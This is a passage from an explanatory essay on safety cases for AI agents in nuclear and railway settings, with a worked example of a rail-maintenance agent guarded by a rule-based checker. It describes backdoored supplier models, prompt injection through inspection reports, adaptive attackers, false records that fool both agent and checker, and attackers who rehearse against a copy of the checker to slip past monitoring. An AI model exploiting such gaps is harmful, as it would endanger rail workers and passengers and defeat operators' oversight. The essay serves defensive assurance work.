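Neither report covers attacks in much depth. Adelard warns that a model bought from a supplier may contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances, and lists attackers' growing use of AI among the factors that could delay adoption. ONR calls AI systems "uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks" and wants operators to trace the origin of all outside data, models and software. These precautions address tampering before delivery, but they would not stop a prompt injection in a document that an untampered model reads later.

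An attacker could also change the result of Adelard's second grading, because someone who wants to cause harm will look for failures that seem normal to monitors and staff. A system whose accidental failures are easy to notice would then belong in the lower row of the table, which raises the risk from low to medium for a minor effect on safety, and from medium to high for a significant one.

### RegLab and real-time monitoring

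The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, held a similar exercise with regulators from countries including Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US. *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes the first round, which was about an AI that monitors live plant data for anomalies. The participants developed a mock case like the British one and added safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. They examined the case in two workshops.

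They thought AI could bring earlier warnings and lower costs. But they concluded that for uses with serious safety consequences, operators must keep several independent layers of protection and show that the training data are accurate and representative. One option was to have physical models or fixed rules corroborate the AI's output, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They also concluded that for these uses, it is not enough for an AI to explain its outputs. Adelard similarly thinks that current "explainable" AI does not give operators explanations that are both correct and understandable.

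The participants also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This could weaken the protection that the rest of the argument relies on. For example, if the operator uses the AI's record to reduce a reactor's margin below a temperature limit from 20 degrees to 5, staff have much less time to respond when the AI misses a fault.

RegLab's participants still regarded technical justification as a challenge, and recommended working groups to write guidance on testing and on the practical limits of AI use. This is compatible with the British result, since a legal framework can allow a safety case that nobody yet knows how to complete. The two results are not fully independent, because ONR took part in both exercises.

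### Before a real application

In both exercises, participants discussed proposed systems. No agent was running, and no red team attacked any of the systems. The participants could identify what evidence an operator would need, but could not tell whether a particular system would pass.

No regulator had to make a licensing decision, either. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* presents it as an advantage that RegLab can explore regulators' expectations without pre-empting such decisions. People can speak more freely when no decision depends on what they say, but they also have less reason to pursue their doubts. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) reports on a later workshop in Korea and on plans for a round on remote operations.

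The British project officially aimed to accelerate the use of AI, which could have made its participants more inclined to conclude that the rules allow it. ONR partly guards against this by stating that its report is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will assess any real application. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

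## A worked example: an agent that plans railway maintenance

Nobody in the nuclear exercises calculated whether a system would pass. This example shows how such a calculation might go for an invented railway agent. The agent reads inspection reports from contractors and railway staff, issues work orders to repair crews, and proposes when a closed section of track can return to traffic. Its most dangerous error would be to propose reopening a section that still has a broken rail or a crew at work. All the numbers for this railway, its agent and its attackers are invented.

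A conventional program, the checker, examines each proposal before the track reopens. It blocks the proposal unless the maintenance records contain an acceptable measurement for every repair and show that all workers and machines have left the line. If the proposal passes, a human controller reopens the track. The safety case does not count the controller's judgement as a safeguard, because someone who sees many correct proposals every day may stop looking closely.

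### The top claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and uses them to design reusable templates. The studies often claim that an AI is no worse than some baseline without setting a numerical limit or showing how well the baseline itself was assured. Many don't say how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is, and at most 10% link claims to monitoring after deployment. The templates therefore require a safety case to state its thresholds, its criteria for good evidence, and the changes that trigger revalidation.

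In that form, the railway's top claim is:

> Between 1 January and 31 March, the agent will cause no more than 0.002 expected harmful releases on the region's secondary lines.

A release is harmful if it reopens track on which a train could derail or hit someone. The operating limits are track without junctions, trains at up to 100 kilometres per hour, and reports in the railway's standard format. The claim covers one configuration of the model, its tools, its permissions and the checker. It expires after three months even if nothing goes wrong, because attackers' methods improve while the agent stays the same. Defects for which the agent never issues a work order are a different hazard and need a separate safety case.

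The target also needs a justification, which RobotCorp's lacked. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest using existing principles for acceptable risk, such as being at least as safe as the system without AI. Suppose that human planners in ten similar regions caused two harmful releases in 20 years, or 0.0025 per region per quarter. The target of 0.002 is slightly stricter. But with only two events, the planners' true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.0004. In that case the agent could meet its target and still cause harmful releases more than four times as often as the planners it replaced.

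Lee and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their own demonstration, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored bids for government contracts. In 200 artificial cases, the pair with the AI was inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. If these are shares of the cases, the difference is less than one case. Consistency also doesn't show that the scores were right, because two reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

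### The argument about attacks

The railway divides its target equally between attacks and the agent's own mistakes, so each gets 0.001 a quarter. The side-claim is that every harmful release belongs to one of these two branches. If an attacker writes an ambiguous report and the agent misreads it, a harmful release that results counts as an attack.

The checker misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals that the agent makes by mistake, so the agent can be allowed one such proposal a quarter. If it makes 2,000 proposals a quarter, no more than 1 in 2,000 can be harmful. The railway could support the claim that the agent meets this limit by reviewing 6,000 representative proposals and finding no harmful errors.

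The branch on attacks needs more claims:

| Claim (all figures invented) | Evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make at most 1,000 attempts a quarter | Message logs and a forecast by security staff | The logs also reveal attempts that fail |
| An attempt produces a harmful proposal at most 0.1% of the time | 3,000 attacks without a success | Real attackers are no better than the testers |
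| The checker misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals | 3,000 harmful proposals, all blocked | The test proposals resemble those that attackers would cause |
| An attack that fools the agent is no more likely to get past the checker | A review of both designs and their data sources | Attackers cannot alter the records that the checker uses |

The rule of three gives both the 0.1% and the 1 in 1,000. A calculation step then combines the figures:

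1,000 attempts × 1/1,000 = 1 harmful proposal a quarter

1 harmful proposal × 1/1,000 = 0.001 harmful releases a quarter

This meets the allowance exactly. Each bound has 95% confidence, so at least one of the two could be wrong up to 10% of the time. The real rates could also be well below the bounds. The side-claims are a larger source of uncertainty, and two defeaters are direct objections to them.

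### Two defeaters

The 3,000 attacks came from a fixed list, but attackers who adapt to the defence have beaten most published defences more than half the time. If half of the quarter's 1,000 attempts succeed, the agent makes 500 harmful proposals and the expected number of harmful releases rises to 0.5 a quarter, or one every six months.

To bring the figure back to 0.001, the checker could miss at most 1 harmful proposal in 500,000. Showing this by testing would take about 1.5 million harmful proposals without a miss. A computer could run these in under three weeks at one a second, but nobody could write 1.5 million realistic and truly different proposals, or be sure they had judged them all correctly. The attacker would also choose which proposals reach the checker, so even a perfect score on random ones would not show that the checker meets this limit. The argument for the checker therefore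 has to rest mainly on analysis of its design.

The other defeater is that the agent and the checker may rely on the same false data. Suppose an attacker hijacks a contractor's account and records a good measurement for a rail that nobody has replaced. The agent proposes reopening the track, and the checker approves because it finds the measurement it requires. The Cambrian line had the same fault, because signallers checked a system by looking at its own screen.

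| Situation (all figures invented) | Harmful proposals a quarter | Share the checker misses | Expected harmful releases a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test bounds hold | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Attackers adapt | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Attackers adapt, but the checker is much better | 500 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.001 |
| As above, but 1% of harmful proposals rest on false records | 500 | About 1 in 100 | 5 |

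In the last row, almost all the harm comes from proposals that the program handles exactly as designed, so a better program would not help. Separate data would help, so the railway could require a reading that neither the agent nor the contractors can alter, either from a measuring train or from a gauge that signs its results electronically. The controller program for driverless trains has its own camera for the same reason.

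### What the analysis has to show

The checker is safe to rely on if its rules are sufficient, the program applies them correctly, and the records are accurate. Track engineers can assess whether the rules are sufficient through a hazard analysis, which might reveal, for example, that the rules ignore drainage. Software engineers can prove that the program applies the rules correctly to every possible input, because the program is short and each proposal is a form with a few fixed fields. Separate instruments and access controls support the claim that the records are accurate.

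Even a formal proof can start from the wrong rules or contain a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the risk that remains. If P is the probability that the argument is right, then

R = P × (risk if it is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose that a checker misses nothing if the argument for it is sound. If the argument is wrong, the earlier tests still suggest that the checker misses no more than 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals, which gives at most 0.5 harmful releases a quarter. To keep R at 0.001, the railway must be 99.8% confident in the argument. Without the tests, a faulty checker might let through all 500 harmful proposals, and the railway would need 99.9998% confidence. The 3,000 tests therefore greatly reduce the confidence the railway needs in the argument, even though they cannot establish the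 miss rate of 1 in 500,000. They would help less if an attacker who controlled the agent could search for and exploit the checker's faults.

The tests are also only as good as the judgement of which proposals are harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probabilities of several events depend on one another. In their example, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging the results is poor. If engineers first confirm that the specification is clear enough to test, the figure falls to 13%.

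The 3,000 failed attacks on the agent now add little to the safety argument, and the railway would keep them mainly to compare model versions. Adaptive red-teaming gives a more realistic estimate of how many harmful proposals the checker has to stop, and so an idea of how good the checker must be.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

The calculation contains two kinds of probability, which Bloomfield and Rushby call internal and external. The internal probability, 0.001, is part of the claim and is how often something happens, while the external probability, 99.8%, is a judgement of how likely an argument is to be right. Most of the dispute is about the external kind.

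The trial in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how demanding external probabilities can be. It used Assurance 2.0 to calculate confidence in a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each. Multiplying the confidences gave almost the same result as adding up the doubts. If the argument for the railway's checker also had seven components, reaching 99.8% would require about 99.97% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence in a judgement such as "the rules are sufficient".

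Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either calculation for general use, because both make confidence fall with every level of the argument. Their new method chooses a calculation according to how the sub-claims relate to one another. They apply it to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
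| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they depend on one another | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | 85% |
| One covers everything the others cover | 90% |
| Each is an independent way to remove the same doubts | 99.7% |

The same evidence can therefore leave almost no doubt or 45% doubt, depending on an assumption that the evidence may not confirm or rule out. (The 76% also uses further estimates of how likely each sub-claim is once the earlier ones hold.) In the railway's case, a proof and a set of tests might be independent ways to remove doubts about the program. But the program, the rules and the records must all be right, so it would be a serious mistake to combine them as if they were alternatives.

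*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA by Graydon and Holloway, covers 12 methods of calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working engineers used them. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway also built examples in which one very weak sub-claim hardly changed the result because many strong ones outweighed it.

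Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound, so a very weak sub-claim would already have failed. This answers the extreme examples, but reviewers might well accept a sub-claim they are 90% sure of, which is far too weak for a case that needs 99.8% confidence.

The result can also depend on where in the argument the author places a doubt. Suppose the railway is 99% confident in six claims about the checker and 50% confident that the checker's data are separate from the agent's. If the author lists all seven as equal parts of the risk, the average is 92%. If the author makes separate data a side-claim, the method multiplies the average of the other six by 50%, and the result is just under 50%. The second treatment is right because the whole argument fails if the data are not separate, but the author has to judge this,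 since the calculation can be done either way.

There are also good arguments for using numbers. Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. As an example against relying on numbers, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. Dong and colleagues argue that the behaviour of machine learning is uncertain enough to require probabilities in the claims themselves. But their measure of reliability assumes that inputs follow a known pattern of use, and an attacker can change that pattern at will.

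As with redundant obstacle detectors, multiplying the agent's failure rate by the checker's is justified only if their failures are unrelated, which is plausible for the agent's own mistakes but not for attacks. The product is still useful for comparing options, because it shows that another 3,000 attacks on the agent would do little for safety, whereas separate data for the checker could prevent almost all the expected harm. That comparison would hold even if the figures were far off, although the risk could not then be claimed to be exactly 0.001.

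Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also assess residual risks separately from probability. The railway could accept a residual doubt about, say, an undiscovered fault in the signed gauges, but not the risk from the shared data, which at five harmful releases a quarter is 5,000 times the allowance.

### Monitoring that could end the case

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the dynamic safety case, in which operators update their confidence in the case's claims with data from the system in use. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that the early work did not explain how to define monitors, connect their results to the safety case, or respond to a violation. One way to do this is with a safety performance indicator, which attaches a measurement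 and a limit to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn these indicators into changes in confidence. For each batch of observations, their method counts the good results r and the violations s, then calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

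disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten good results give 83% belief and 17% uncertainty. Nine good results and one violation give 75% belief, 8% disbelief and the same 17% uncertainty. The method adds this evidence to what the operator already believed, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations, so confidence falls immediately after a violation and recovers slowly. Herd and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulation with a network that detects traffic cones. They counted a video frame as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones.

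The simulator tracked the position of every cone, but a railway operator has no automatic way to tell whether a reopened track was safe. The operator needs leading indicators, which give early warning, as well as lagging indicators, which count harm. For the maintenance agent, a useful leading indicator is the number of harmful proposals that the checker blocks.

| Observation (all figures invented) | What it contradicts | Response |
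|---|---|---|
| One harmful release | The top claim | Withdraw the safety case and let the agent only draft proposals |
| Four blocked proposals traced to attacks in one quarter | The 0.1% success rate | Suspend the agent and repeat the attack tests |
| More than 1,000 attempts in a quarter | The forecast of attacks | Recalculate the risk and restrict who can send reports |
| A repair record that disagrees with the measuring train | The truth of the checker's data | Stop reopening track on the basis of that source |
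| A much stronger attacking model becomes available | The claim that testers match real attackers | Test again with the stronger model |

A single harmful release should end the case immediately, not just reduce confidence by a few points. If the expected number of harmful releases is 0.001 a quarter, the chance of seeing at least one is 0.1%, and if it is 0.5, the chance is 39%. One release therefore favours the worse figure by nearly 400 to 1, while a quarter without any favours the better figure by only about 1.6 to 1. Ordinary probability supports the choice by Herd and colleagues to react strongly to violations and only slightly to their absence, although their method deliberately departs from the usual statistical update.

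The railway would detect an adaptive attacker much sooner by counting blocked proposals. If the 0.1% bound is right, fewer than 2% of quarters will have four or more successful attacks. An attacker who succeeds in half of 1,000 attempts a quarter will cause five or six harmful proposals a day, so the railway could suspend the agent at the fourth block, within about a day. If the checker misses 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals, the expected number released before the fourth block is 0.004. Suspending the agent at the first block would reduce this to 0.001, but if attacks succeeded at the 0.1% bound, the agent would be suspended in 63% of quarters.

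These figures hold only if the checker blocks some attacks before it misses one. An attacker with a copy of the checker could test messages in private and send only one that works, and the log would show nothing unusual. Monitoring can therefore limit the damage from most attackers, but it cannot replace the analysis of the checker.

### When the supplier updates the model

If the supplier releases a new model, the old test results no longer apply to the agent. Lee and colleagues have a template for this, with the top claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The owner supports this claim with a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version, evidence that indicators are within their limits, and a record of who approved the change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also proposes linking design proofs,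 monitoring and updates so that the safety case changes with the system.

The template requires only that the new model show no statistically significant deterioration, which is too weak a test for the railway. Suppose the old model resisted all 3,000 attacks and the new one fails four times. If the two were equally good, all four failures would fall on the new model about 6% of the time, so the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. Yet the upper bound on attackers' success rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, which triples the expected number of harmful releases at that bound. The railway should therefore also compare the new model with the limit in its safety case.

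Software can help track which evidence still applies. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes recording each test result in machine-readable form and tying it to a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested. An automated gate then blocks any release that lacks the required results. One rule Zhao suggests for combining two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 is to use the lower score. This would be too optimistic for a system in which every part must work. If the agent worked 80% of the time and a second program worked 60% of the time, both might work at once only 40% of the time.

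For a new model, the railway would repeat the tests of ordinary mistakes and the adaptive attacks, and let the agent only draft proposals until the results were in. The hazard analysis and the proof of the checker would still apply if the form, the rules and the data sources had not changed. Relying on the checker therefore also lets the railway keep its most expensive evidence when the supplier withdraws a model. To use the agent at junctions, however, the railway would have to redo the hazard analysis and prove the new rules, even if the model stayed the same.
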